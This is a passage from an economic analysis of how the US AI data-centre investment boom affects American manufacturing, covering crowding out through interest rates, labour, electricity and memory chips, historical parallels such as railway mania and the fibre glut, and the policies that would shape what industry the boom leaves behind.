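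The amount of production that could move to the United States limits how many jobs could return. In the earlier example, $500 billion of spending on data centres includes about $288 billion of foreign work on servers and storage. If American factories did all of that work at the average value added per worker, they would need about 1.2 million more people. Chip plants produce far more per worker than the average factory, and at twice the average, they would need about 600,000. The larger number is close to the 1.3 million jobs that factories regained between 2010 and 2019, but returning factory employment to its 2000 level would take 4.6 million.

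## What the boom takes from other industries

The AI boom has probably made it more expensive for other American manufacturers to borrow money, hire electricians and buy memory chips. Factory construction has fallen sharply while data centres have gone up at record speed. Factory building would have fallen anyway as companies finished the plants that recent subsidies encouraged. Some prominent economists blame the boom for the decline, but national figures can't show how much of it is due to AI.

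Economists call it crowding out when a boom raises the price of capital, labor, electricity or parts, and other companies invest or produce less as a result. They usually apply the term to government borrowing, but Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro Research was applying it to AI by August 2025, according to *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect* (Ma, 2025).

### Krugman's argument

In *AI Versus Everything Else*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that AI companies must now compete with everyone else for money, because unemployment is fairly low and inflation is high. Interest rates therefore rise until some borrowers give up. In a slump, the extra spending need not hurt other investors and may even help them, because companies invest more when the economy is stronger.

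Those borrowers are unlikely to be the ones buying AI chips. The yearly cost of owning an asset is roughly:

annual cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate)

AI chips lose value quickly, so interest is a small part of their annual cost. Suppose a server loses a quarter of its value each year and a factory building loses a thirtieth. If interest rates rise from 6% to 7.3%, the server's annual cost rises by 4% and the factory's by 14%.

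Krugman's main evidence is that, as a share of GDP, investment in information-processing equipment and software has risen since the start of 2023 while all other investment has fallen. When he repeats the calculation for the technology boom of the 1990s, he finds that other investment rose too.

He thinks foreign money explains most of the difference. A country can invest only what it saves plus what it borrows from abroad:

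investment = domestic saving + net borrowing from abroad

If American companies spend an extra $300 billion on data centres, then Americans must save more, foreigners must lend more, or other investment must fall by $300 billion. In the 1990s foreigners lent more. Krugman sees no sign of a similar inflow in the latest balance-of-payments figures.

A shift in investment from factories to data centres could be profitable for the country and still leave it with fewer factories. Defenders of the boom could argue that investors are moving money to better uses. Krugman replies that tax breaks subsidise data centres, and that private companies make huge mistakes too, such as the $80 billion Meta spent on its virtual-reality "metaverse". Neither of his points shows that AI is a bad investment.

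### More data centres, fewer factories

The most detailed figures come from the Harvard economist Jason Furman. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he estimates that spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. All other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, a difference of about $235 billion a year. Factory building fell by 22% in a year, after adjusting for construction costs.

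The table shows Furman's slightly earlier figures, for the year to August 2026, as reported in *This Graph of Data Center Spending Compared to All Other Construction* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Type of construction | Change in spending |
|---|---|
| Data centres | +64.5% |
| Energy infrastructure | +4.1% |
| Apartment buildings | −5.6% |
| Health care | −10.1% |
| Shops | −10.1% |
| Education | −12.6% |
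| Factories | Almost −24% |

Stephen Moore, an economist who has advised President Trump, drew the opposite conclusion from one of Furman's charts. In *Data Centers Are Now Biggest Source of New Blue-Collar Jobs*, Moore (2026) calls the crowding-out argument "twisted" and says the chart shows that data centres are "the key to the reindustrialization of America".

Moore is right that the boom employs many manual workers. Contractors who wire data centres, factories and offices added 80,600 jobs in the year to November (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*). But these are construction jobs, and Furman's figures show factory building falling faster than any other type of construction. The figures would support Moore only if data centres counted as factories, which they do not in official statistics.

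The gap between data centres and factories has stayed wide. In October data-centre construction passed an annual rate of $100 billion for the first time, reaching $105.2 billion, up 93.9% from a year earlier, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). Factory construction was down 16.8% from a year earlier and at its lowest since December 2022, according to *数据中心建设持续爆发 10月非住宅建筑支出增长* (CFi.CN, 2026). These October figures are not adjusted for rising costs, so the amount of factory building probably fell by more. Maleyev (2026), an economist at the accounting firm KPMG, reported after the May figures that construction input costs were rising at their fastest pace since 2022.

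The evidence on housing is mixed. Investment in data centres and information-processing hardware now exceeds investment in housing (Ma, 2026, *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*). Private residential construction fell by 5.5% in September alone, to an annual rate of $848.8 billion, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. But its *Monthly New Residential Construction, October 2026* (2026) puts housing starts at an annual rate of 1.31 million in October, 2.8% more than a year earlier. That change has a margin of error of ±16.5 percentage points, so starts could easily have fallen. Building permits, which are a better guide to future work, were down 8.7%.

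A June 2026 study by the McKinsey Global Institute found a similar pattern over a longer period. In the three years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, investment in data-centre buildings tripled and total technology investment grew by 50%. Total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because much of the investment outside technology, software and research fell relative to GDP. The institute estimates that dealing with the country's riskiest import dependencies could take an additional $2 trillion of manufacturing investment, less than two and a half years of data-centre spending at the current rate. *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom* (Singhal, Kortis and Mischke, 2026), the researchers' summary of the findings in Time magazine, argues that AI has yet to reshape investment across the wider industrial economy.

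### Interest rates

The AI boom hurts manufacturers through higher interest rates if it is a large part of the reason rates have risen and if manufacturers need to borrow. Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for data centres out of their profits. In 2026, spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle should for the first time exceed the cash their businesses generate, reaching more than $800 billion, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The companies and their partners now raise much more money from banks, bond investors and private lenders, who might also lend to manufacturers.

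Long-term interest rates have risen steeply. The rate on a standard 30-year mortgage rose from about 6% just before the Iran war to almost 7.3% by early October, according to *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (Krugman, 2026). If a manufacturer's borrowing costs rose as much, a $500 million loan for a new plant would cost about $6.5 million more a year in interest.

It's harder to say how much of the rise is due to AI. The war also raised energy prices and inflation, which makes lenders demand higher rates. Krugman wrote in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026) that economists he respects explained the rise quite differently and that he still had some doubts. His best guess was that AI investment was the main cause and the war had added to the rise.

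Furman's simulation suggests that the boom has displaced little production overall. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if data-centre investment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 the extra investment had reached 1.3% of GDP, of which about one percentage point went on imported equipment. That leaves roughly 0.3 points for American producers, and in the simulation GDP is about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. The rest of the economy therefore produces about as much as it would have otherwise, though higher interest rates may have shifted some of that production away from homes and factories. Furman points out that the model is only one way to estimate this.

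Manufacturers differ in how much they depend on lenders. GE Vernova has billions of dollars in cash and is buying back its own shares, so expensive loans aren't holding it back. They are a much bigger problem for a family firm that needs to borrow for a new production line. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that manufacturers would feel the loss of capital acutely because they were already dealing with tariffs, and that small businesses were scaling back their investment plans. *Data centers fueled a building boom. Now it's a fight for capital* (Obando, 2026) reports that by December, data-centre developers were borrowing so much that they were limiting manufacturers' access to capital.

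### Skilled labour

Data centres need many of the same electricians, pipefitters and welders as factories. Competition for them hurts manufacturers if these workers are scarce and new ones take a long time to train. In November 2025 the construction industry was short of about 439,000 workers, and data-centre work paid up to 30% more than typical construction jobs, according to the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026).

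*GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates how many more skilled workers AI projects will need by 2030. It assumes about five person-years of work for each megawatt of data centres and six for each megawatt of new generating capacity. At those rates, building 50 gigawatts of each would take 550,000 person-years, or 110,000 people working for five years. The study's own estimates are around 63,000 additional workers if the boom soon fades, more than 100,000 if AI spreads as personal computers did, and more than 140,000 if it changes the economy as much as electricity did.

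Even the highest estimate looks manageable for the country as a whole. Spread over five years, 140,000 workers is 28,000 a year across ten trades, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 81,000 openings a year for electricians alone. But most of those openings are to replace people who leave, and an apprenticeship takes four or five years. Data centres are also concentrated in a few areas, so a manufacturer building near one may have to wait for a crew even if electricians are available elsewhere.

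Pay is already rising faster in those areas. In the 12 states with the most data-centre construction, KPMG found that weekly pay for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists rose by nearly 7% a year between early 2024 and early 2026, compared with about 4% across all industries nationwide. Over two years the gap adds about 6% to the cost of these workers. If they account for a fifth of the cost of a factory building, its total cost rises by a little over 1%. Delays are probably a bigger problem for factories, because data-centre developers can book crews far ahead and pay for their travel and housing.

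Homebuilders offer the clearest evidence of competition for workers, though even that is ambiguous. In a September survey by the National Association of Home Builders, an average of 47% of builders reported shortages across nine trades, up from 42% in April 2025 and more than at any time in the housing boom of 2004–06. Residential contractors cut 27,800 jobs in the year to November, while non-residential contractors were hiring. One developer told Osmonbekov that his crews get "booked out or pulled away" when a large nearby data centre is recruiting.

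If data centres were the main reason for the decline in residential work, homebuilders would have to raise pay quickly to keep their staff. But pay at residential electrical contractors rose by only 2.6% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6.7% at other electrical contractors. Slow pay growth and falling employment suggest that fewer people are buying new homes. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, attributes the slump mostly to high mortgage rates and house prices. AI may have contributed to the high mortgage rates, in which case it hurts homebuilders more by raising buyers' borrowing costs than by drawing away electricians. *Are Data Centers Worsening America's Housing Crisis?* (Tozer, 2026) finds that the effect varies widely with location and local market conditions.

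The boom is starting to draw more workers into the building trades. North America's Building Trades Unions had record numbers of members and apprentices in 2025, according to the Associated Press (2026). A boilermakers' union in southwestern Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a new class. Some of these people will be available to build factories in the 2030s, so higher pay now may ease the shortage later.

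### Electricity

Data centres raise other users' electricity costs if demand grows faster than companies can build power stations and power lines. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts of American data centres to be complete by 2032. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours, more than a third of the electricity the country generates today.

The clearest increase so far is in the region run by PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which power stations offer to be available when demand is highest, and customers pay for this capacity through their bills. The annual charge is roughly:

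annual charge = customer's peak demand × daily capacity price × 365

The last column applies this to a factory with a peak demand of 50 megawatts.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Annual charge for the factory |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $0.5 million |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $4.9 million |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $6.0 million |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $6.1 million |

Prices for the last two years would have been higher without a cap. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total for the year starting in June 2025. Closures of old power stations and changes to the auction's rules also raised the price.

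The increase does little harm to most manufacturers, because electricity is only 1% or 2% of their costs. Natural gas, which many factories burn directly, was also about 25% cheaper in America in May 2026 than its 2025 average, according to McKinsey. The increase is most dangerous for the few industries that use enormous amounts of electricity. If the factory in the table ran constantly, its capacity charge would have risen by about $13 per megawatt-hour. An aluminium smelter uses roughly 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, so the same increase would add about $180 to the cost of each tonne.

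Data-centre developers can also outbid smelters for power. The American aluminium industry has said that a new smelter needs a long-term power contract at around $40 per megawatt-hour. Analysts estimated that Microsoft agreed to pay more than $100 for power from Three Mile Island. At $100, electricity alone would cost a smelter $1,400 per tonne of aluminium, compared with $560 at $40.

In early 2026, Century Aluminum sold the site of its closed smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, which has a large grid connection, to the data-centre developer TeraWulf. Century had shut the smelter in 2022, with the loss of about 600 jobs, because electricity prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Data centres did not cause the closure, but the sale ended any realistic chance of reopening the smelter. Century has since joined Emirates Global Aluminium's plan to build a much larger smelter in Oklahoma, so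 the United States could still end up making more aluminium if the companies can secure affordable power.

### Memory chips

AI companies' demand for memory hurts the many other manufacturers that need chips from the same production lines. High-bandwidth memory for AI takes up about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory of the same capacity, so when a memory maker switches a line to AI products, it produces far less for everyone else. In December 2025 Micron, the only large American memory maker, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers so that it could supply bigger, faster-growing customers.

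Krugman names carmakers and computer makers among the industries suffering from the soaring prices. According to *Markets and the Fed Are Trying to Cool the AI Boom* (Sen, 2026), John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in September that there had been "sharp increases in the prices of goods essential for the AI buildout", and that the prices of other products containing these goods were starting to rise too.

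The increase in memory prices affects some products much more than others. If a $40,000 car contains $100 of memory and the price of memory doubles, the car costs 0.25% more to make. An $800 laptop with the same amount of memory costs 12.5% more, but few laptops are made in American factories. A shortage would hurt American manufacturing more than high prices would, because a carmaker can't finish a car if even one cheap chip is missing, as carmakers learned in 2021. High prices also benefit American industry by helping Micron pay for its new fabs in Idaho and New York.

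### The exchange rate

Foreign lending can relieve the pressure on interest rates, but it may hurt manufacturers by strengthening the dollar. Foreign investors need dollars to buy American shares and bonds. If AI attracts enough foreign money to make the dollar stronger than it would otherwise be, American goods become more expensive abroad and imports become cheaper at home.

The AI boom seems to have done little so far to price American manufacturers out of world markets. The dollar fell by about 9% against other major currencies in 2025, while AI investment soared. Furman finds that the overall trade balance has been roughly unchanged, because the deficit in AI equipment has surged but the deficit in everything else has shrunk. If the boom were pricing manufacturers out, the non-AI deficit would normally have grown. Tariffs may have hidden some of the effect by reducing other imports,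 and the dollar might have fallen further without AI.

Krugman's contrast with the 1990s is therefore less encouraging for manufacturers than it first appears. The inflow of foreign money let Americans invest more in everything, but the dollar rose strongly in the second half of the decade. The current-account deficit, which is close to the trade deficit, grew from about 1.5% of GDP in 1995 to almost 4% in 2000. Manufacturers could borrow more easily but had more trouble selling abroad. A larger inflow today would probably help and hurt them in the same ways.

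### Other reasons for the fall in factory building

Factory construction had risen so fast that some decline was inevitable. It roughly tripled between 2021 and mid-2024, as companies built chip and battery plants with help from the CHIPS Act and other subsidies. Poleg's *The Buildout That Broke Away* shows that factory building was already growing strongly before data centres pulled far ahead. Factory construction began to fall in the second half of 2024, well before interest rates rose sharply in 2026, so the boom can't have caused the early part of the decline by raising rates.

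Construction spending also falls when a factory is finished. TSMC has completed the building for its second Arizona fab and is now installing machines. The Census figures count the building but not most of the production equipment, so measured spending on the fab falls as it gets closer to making chips.

The economist Alex Tabarrok raised a similar objection to Krugman in October. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026), he argued that the construction figures can't show what companies would have built without the AI boom, and that tariffs, uncertainty and fading subsidies may also have discouraged investment. Other private construction fell by about $88 billion in the year to August, while data-centre construction rose by only $36 billion. If data centres had simply taken builders from other projects, the two numbers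 should be closer. The boom could explain more of the fall if it raised interest rates, because most AI spending is on equipment that the construction figures leave out.

A falling share of GDP can also be misleading. Furman's "other" investment has shrunk as a share of GDP but grown in dollars, from about $4.8 trillion to $5.4 trillion, as GDP rose from an average of roughly $28.5 trillion in 2023–24 to more than $33 trillion now. Much of that growth in investment was inflation, and some was software, which Furman counts as other investment. In 2017 dollars, private investment excluding information-processing equipment and software was about $2.93 trillion in the second quarter of 2023 and $2.89 trillion three years later, based on figures from EconoTimes. The subtraction is approximate because of how statisticians adjust for prices, but it suggests that investment outside technology has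 stagnated rather than collapsed.

McKinsey's longer-run figures suggest that investment weakened before the AI boom. Net investment, which excludes the replacement of worn-out assets, peaked at about 6% of American GDP in 2000 and has stayed between 3% and 4% since 2010. McKinsey also finds that manufacturing costs about 50% more in advanced economies than in China, mainly because higher productivity doesn't make up for higher wages. A company might therefore decide against building a factory in America even if it could borrow cheaply and find all the electricians it needed.

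To separate these causes, researchers could leave out the subsidised chip and battery plants and compare similar manufacturers in counties near new data centres with those in counties far from them. A larger fall in new factory projects near data centres would point to displacement, since tariffs and weak demand should affect companies making similar goods about equally in both groups. But developers choose places with plentiful power, which may also attract factories, so the best comparison might be with places where developers cancelled data centres, as in Bahar and Wright's revised study.

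That comparison would capture local competition for electricians and power but not the effect of interest rates, which rise everywhere at once. To measure that effect, researchers could compare manufacturers whose loans came up for renewal in 2026 with similar ones whose interest rates were fixed for years. They would still need to know how much of the rise in rates was due to AI. To estimate this, they could compare how far bond yields move in the hours after a hyperscaler announces unexpectedly large spending plans with how far they move after news of the war.

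## What would remain when the building slows

If AI companies slowed construction, the United States would keep the data-centre buildings, the power plants and grid connections, and any factories and skills that other customers could use. Most of the chips would be obsolete within about six years. American makers of electrical and cooling equipment could lose a larger share of their sales than chip makers would, because their products need replacing only after decades.

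### Why orders can fall while AI use rises

A supplier's sales depend on how much computing capacity its customers add each year and how much old equipment they replace:

annual orders = capacity added + capacity replaced

Suppose American data centres start with 40 gigawatts of AI capacity and add 20 gigawatts a year for two years, after which growth slows. Electrical equipment lasts 20 years and chips last four, so each year owners replace a twentieth of the equipment and a quarter of the chips.

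| Year | Capacity added | Capacity at year end | Orders for electrical equipment | Orders for chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 22 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 23 | 35 |
| 3 | 10 | 90 | 14 | 30 |
| 4 | 5 | 95 | 9.5 | 27.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 95 | 4.8 | 23.8 |

Capacity never falls, and AI use could still grow in the fifth year if new chips were more efficient than the ones they replaced. But orders for electrical equipment fall by almost 80% from their peak, while chip orders fall by about a third. A switchgear industry that had built enough factories to supply 23 gigawatts a year would need only a fifth of them.

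The real fall in electrical orders could be steeper than in the example, which assumes that data centres contain equipment of every age. Most of their equipment is new and won't wear out until the 2040s. Chip makers can't count on replacement orders either, since an AI company that is losing money may run its old chips for longer or shut them down.

American factories are most exposed to this problem because they are strongest in long-lived products. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data centre, about three-quarters of the domestic value added came from construction, electrical equipment and cooling. Turbine and transformer makers can sell to utilities instead, but a plant that makes switchboards only for data centres has no such customers.

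### How long each asset lasts

Companies don't yet know how long AI chips will stay useful. In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested the company might need government backing for its debts if chips had short lives, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). OpenAI quickly said it wasn't seeking such help.

An AI chip usually becomes uneconomic before it stops working. If a new chip does three times as many calculations with the same electricity, a data centre with a limited power supply can triple its output by replacing chips that still work. But if power is plentiful and new chips are scarce, the old ones can still be run profitably on easier tasks.

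The table gives rough, typical lifetimes.

| Asset | Useful life | Other uses if AI demand slows |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 4–6 years | Less demanding computing |
| Data-centre buildings | 30 years or more, with new machinery along the way | Cloud services; few uses outside computing |
| Grid connections | 40 years or more | Any large electricity user at that site |
| Gas power plants | 30–40 years | Homes and other businesses |
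| Factories | Decades for the building, 10–20 years for most machines | Other customers, if the product suits them |
| Trained workers | Up to 40 years, if they keep practising | Other employers |

Computers and networking equipment account for $7 billion of the data centre's $10 billion cost, so its owner would have to spend most of that again within about six years to keep it up to date. The grid connection may be the most useful part for manufacturers. A data-centre developer bought Century Aluminum's smelter site in Kentucky for its large grid connection, and a factory could one day take over a disused data centre for the same reason.

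### Railways

British investors poured money into railways for about five years in the 1840s, a boom known as the Railway Mania. Relative to the size of the economy, they spent the equivalent of $4–5 trillion in the United States today, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. The new lines cost more than expected and earned less. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010), Odlyzko argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing demand would be too low.

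Britain kept its railways and its economy came to depend on them, although it had built more than it needed. Odlyzko (2016) cites Mark Casson's estimate that on the eve of the First World War, a better-planned network could have served the country with 25–35% less track and a similar saving in cost. *Railway mania of the 1860s* describes how building surged again in the 1860s, even though hardly anyone wanted to buy ordinary railway shares after the losses of the 1840s.

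The labourers who built the railways did much worse than the railways themselves. In 1847 railway construction employed about twice as many labourers as the British Army had soldiers, but about three-quarters of those jobs disappeared within three years.

Equipment makers had a similar experience in the United States, where a railroad boom ended in the financial panic of 1873. Ahamed (2026), who has written a history of the panic, considers that boom the most significant precedent for today's AI spending. The Baldwin Locomotive Works in Philadelphia built more than 400 locomotives in 1873 and only about 130 in 1875. By the early 1880s it was building more than 500 a year because the railroads were expanding again, and replacement orders alone would not have kept a factory that size busy.

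### Fibre-optic cable

In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use. Deseret News reported in June 2001 that 95% of fibre lines were idle. The investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 9% of the world's fibre was in use, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). The companies objected to counting "dark" fibre, which has no lasers attached, as part of a glut, because spare strands cost little to lay while a trench is open. But falling prices suggest there was a glut of working lines too. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 telephone calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million.

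The glut badly hurt the factories that had supplied the boom. Corning, the largest maker of fibre, idled plants and laid off 12,000 workers. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, cut 16,000 jobs, and the equipment maker Lucent announced up to 20,000 more cuts, according to *Optical giants make crucial decisions* (2002). Lucent also sold its fibre-cable business to the Japanese company Furukawa, CNNMoney (2001) reported.

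Equipment makers had made their position worse by lending customers the money to buy their products. Tunguz, a technology investor, puts Lucent's lending commitments at $8.1 billion and finds that between a third and four-fifths of the value of such loans went unpaid. He compares this lending with NVIDIA's investments in some of its own customers. A supplier that invests in its customers can lose its sales and its investment at the same time.

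The cables and some of their makers survived. Fibre from the boom now carries much of the internet's traffic. In January 2026 Corning signed a $6 billion agreement to supply Meta with fibre and cable and to expand Corning's factories in North Carolina, according to Construction Dive. The United States kept an important industry, but the recovery came far too late for most of the people who lost their jobs in 2001.

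### How the AI boom differs

Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that society gained from earlier booms even when investors lost money, because the infrastructure lasted for decades and its owners couldn't capture all the benefits. He doubts that AI will follow this pattern, partly because chips have short lives. The investor Paul Kedrosky makes a similar argument about data centres. Mandel's comparison between data centres and railway track therefore works for the buildings and their power supply but not for the computers, which cost much more.

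AI companies are using far more of what they build than the fibre companies did. Construction Dive reports that data centres leased to other companies are almost as full as they have ever been. This is reassuring, but tenants may be paying rent with investors' money rather than revenue from AI, in which case occupancy would fall if the investors stopped funding them.

How much industry remains also depends on where the equipment is made. British ironworks and engineering firms supplied the Railway Mania, and American plants made much of the fibre equipment of the 1990s, but Asian factories make most of the computers for AI. A crash would therefore eliminate fewer American factory jobs than the size of the boom suggests, but even a successful boom will leave fewer American factories behind.

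Delays could help American suppliers by spreading the boom over more years. Chen (2026) reports in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging* that power shortages and slow permits could push hundreds of billions of dollars of spending into later years. If data centres need 100 gigawatts of switchgear, a supplier would rather sell it over ten years than over five, because it could build a plant half the size and keep it busy for twice as long.

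### Foxconn and Microsoft in Mount Pleasant

In July 2017 Foxconn announced plans to build a flat-screen factory in Mount Pleasant, a village in south-eastern Wisconsin. It promised to invest $10 billion and create 13,000 jobs, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *Does Microsoft’s Data Center Make the Foxconn Fail Worth it?* The state offered nearly $3 billion in tax breaks, or about $230,000 per job. Foxconn didn't keep those promises, and Governor Tony Evers later cut the offer to $80 million and tied it to actual jobs and investment, as Fortune (2023) reports.

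The results come from the state's economic development agency, WEDC.

| | Promised in 2017 | Achieved by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion | $717 million |
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,242 |
| State tax credits | Nearly $3 billion | $62.9 million |

Foxconn created less than a tenth of the promised jobs, and each one cost the state about $51,000 in tax credits. The state avoided a much larger loss because it paid only for results. Mount Pleasant took a bigger risk by borrowing to prepare the site before the factory existed. Foxconn now makes servers there, and in November 2025 it announced another $569 million of investment, so AI may rescue part of the original project.

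Microsoft has bought much of the remaining land for data centres. In one deal it agreed to pay $100 million for land and build at least four data centres without public financial incentives, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Its first site there has a capacity of 450 megawatts and cost $3.3 billion, and a $4 billion second site is due to open in 2027 (Lockwood, in *Mount Pleasant*). In January 2026 Microsoft proposed another $13.3 billion of projects, according to the county's development corporation, RCEDC. That brings the total to about $20 billion, twice what Foxconn promised.

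The data centres will provide far fewer than 13,000 jobs. At the staffing rate in OpenAI's plans, the 450-megawatt site would have about 360 permanent workers. The village president said residents were thrilled that Microsoft was coming "irrespective of the jobs". They have reason to be pleased, since the deal may let the village pay off its Foxconn debts seven to 14 years early, according to WPR's *Mount Pleasant Approves Microsoft Deal on Foxconn Land*. Wisconsin did find a user for the land and infrastructure it had prepared for a factory, but most of the new investment isn't in manufacturing.

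### How temporary demand can leave lasting industry

A temporary boom can make an industry permanently more competitive through learning by doing. Economists often assume that a producer's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its total past output doubles:

unit cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 15%, a company's 800th transformer costs 39% less to make than its 100th, because its total output has doubled three times. The company may then be able to compete with imports after the boom ends. But the economist Lanier Benkard found that Lockheed lost much of what it had learned about building its TriStar airliner when it cut production in the 1970s. A transformer plant that lays off its experienced winders could lose its advantage in the same way.

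Sunk investment has a similar effect. A company will usually keep running a factory it has already paid for, as TSMC probably would in Arizona. If the owner goes bankrupt, another company can buy the factory cheaply. Suppliers and technical colleges that set up nearby during the boom may also stay, making the area more attractive to other manufacturers.

Finland after the Second World War offers some of the best evidence that temporary demand can do this. From 1944 to 1952 it had to send the Soviet Union war reparations worth an average of 4% of Finnish GDP each year. Two-thirds of the goods demanded were machinery, ships and other metal products, although 60% of Finnish workers were in farming and forestry. Finland had built 14 large ships between 1924 and 1938, and it built 581 during the reparations period. The state paid manufacturers' costs plus a limited profit, advanced them up to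 half the price, and helped to train workers.

*War Reparations, Structural Change, and Intergenerational Mobility* (Mitrunen, 2024) compares the industries that made reparation goods with other Finnish industries and with the same industries in Norway, which paid no reparations. The Finnish reparation industries stayed larger long after the last shipment. Most of the lasting gain came from advanced heavy industry, which had to improve its methods and hire skilled workers. Industries that could fill the orders with their existing plants probably gained less. By this logic, an American company that learns to make large transformers is more likely to leave a lasting industry than one that runs an existing cable plant longer.

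American wartime factories had long-lasting effects too. During the Second World War the military placed many large new plants outside the main industrial areas, for reasons largely unrelated to local economic prospects. Garin and Rothbaum (2024), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, compare counties that received these plants with similar counties that did not. Most of the plants kept operating after the war, often under private owners who bought them for a small fraction of their cost. Manufacturing employment in the host counties stayed higher for most of the century. Men born there before the war later earned about $1,200 more a year (in 2020 dollars) than men from the comparison counties.

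Garin and Rothbaum warn against expecting the same from new plants today. The wartime factories later sold to a world that wanted American goods and had few other suppliers, and they employed many semi-skilled workers with strong unions. Modern plants are more automated and face tougher foreign competition. Garin and Rothbaum also re-examined large plants that opened in the late twentieth century and found no similar effect on local wages.

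The national gains from the wartime plants were also modest. *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?* (Jaworski and Yang, 2025) estimates that the plants made Americans about 0.6% better off, since some of the growth in host counties would otherwise have happened elsewhere. Much of the investment had no peacetime use. Estimates of how much of the plants' value civilian industry could use range from 15% to 75%, and one historian suggests a quarter to a third.

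In wartime aircraft production, higher demand raised productivity mainly in plants that were already close to full capacity. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, used shifts in the military's need for different types of aircraft to separate the effect of orders from other reasons why some plants were more productive. In Ilzetzki's earlier results, a 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about 0.2%. Plants near capacity had to find better methods, outsource work and reduce absenteeism, while plants with spare capacity could use more of it. Learning is therefore more likely in GE Vernova's turbine factories, which are full, than in a factory with idle machines.

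### How long equipment makers expect the boom to last

Many equipment makers expect strong growth until about 2028–30, and they are trying to make customers share the risk. Barry Powell, who runs Siemens's electrical products business in North America, told Construction Dive that many customers were signing two- or three-year contracts for fixed volumes. He told Reuters (Aeppel) that customers that miss their targets pay a penalty of several million dollars. Siemens has opened a $190 million plant in Fort Worth and announced two more in Georgia and Texas.

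Powell expects growth to slow after 2028 or 2029, from 15–20% a year to 6–8%. If these figures describe annual sales, Siemens's factories will stay busy. But if they describe the total capacity of data centres, a slowdown from 17.5% to 7%, the midpoints of those ranges, would cut annual additions by about half, as in the switchgear example.

Chip companies have secured longer commitments. Memory makers have committed up to 70% of their capacity under three- to five-year contracts (Han, 2026, *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*). Customers of Infineon, a German maker of power chips, are also reserving capacity several years ahead (Chen, 2026, *Infineon sees AI demand outpacing supply as customers lock in long-term capacity*). Such contracts protect a supplier from a short slump but cover only a small part of a factory's life. A plant that needs 15 years of orders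 to repay its cost would still have to find customers for another ten years after a five-year contract ended.

Other companies are relying on large order books. Caterpillar's reached $78 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost double that of a year earlier (Owens, 2026, *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*). The company is also bringing back a large gas engine it stopped making in 2022 (Owens, 2026, *Caterpillar sales surpass $20B as generators for data centers take off*), which suggests that a manufacturer can revive a product after a few years if it still has the designs and expertise. Generac, best known for household generators, is spending $250 million to equip factories to make data-centre models and expects to hire about 1,000 people. Its chief executive told Reuters that everyone was wondering how long the building would continue.

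Smaller suppliers have fewer ways to protect themselves. Southeastern Hose, a family firm in Georgia, gets about two-thirds of its revenue from data centres. It has added 60 workers and now employs 150. Its vice president, Trey Travis, expects demand to level off around 2030, but hoses wear out, so existing data centres will keep buying replacements. He is also trying to keep his steel and petrochemical customers from before the boom. Krohne, which makes flowmeters, has a simpler alternative, because wastewater plants use the same technology.

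Aeppel reports that some manufacturers are holding back for fear of a crash, even though Wood Mackenzie expects American data centres to double their annual spending on electrical equipment between 2025 and 2030, to $66 billion. ABB says it is adding capacity in small steps. Barclays has warned that new factories could make it harder for suppliers to raise prices, according to EconoTimes' *Barclays Warns Capacity Expansion Could Squeeze AI Data Center Suppliers’ Pricing* (2026). Automation World's *AI Data Centers are Rewriting the Rules for Industrial Manufacturers* reports that major makers of power and cooling equipment have announced nearly $4.5 billion of American factory expansion over the past five years. That is less than 1% of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone. This caution reduces the risk of idle factories later, but it also means the boom will leave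 fewer new factories behind.

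## Policies that would decide the outcome

At the end of 2026, the federal government helps American suppliers of AI infrastructure mainly with tariffs and tax breaks. Neither requires a data-centre developer to buy American equipment, and the tariff on chips does not apply to most imported AI servers. Asking developers that receive public help to use American electrical and cooling equipment would probably raise factory output more cheaply than taxing servers, if American plants had the capacity to fill the orders.

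| Premise | Policies that could secure it | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reaches American factories, and plants take root | Tariffs, domestic-content rules, purchase commitments | Metals tariffs in force; no content rule for private data centres |
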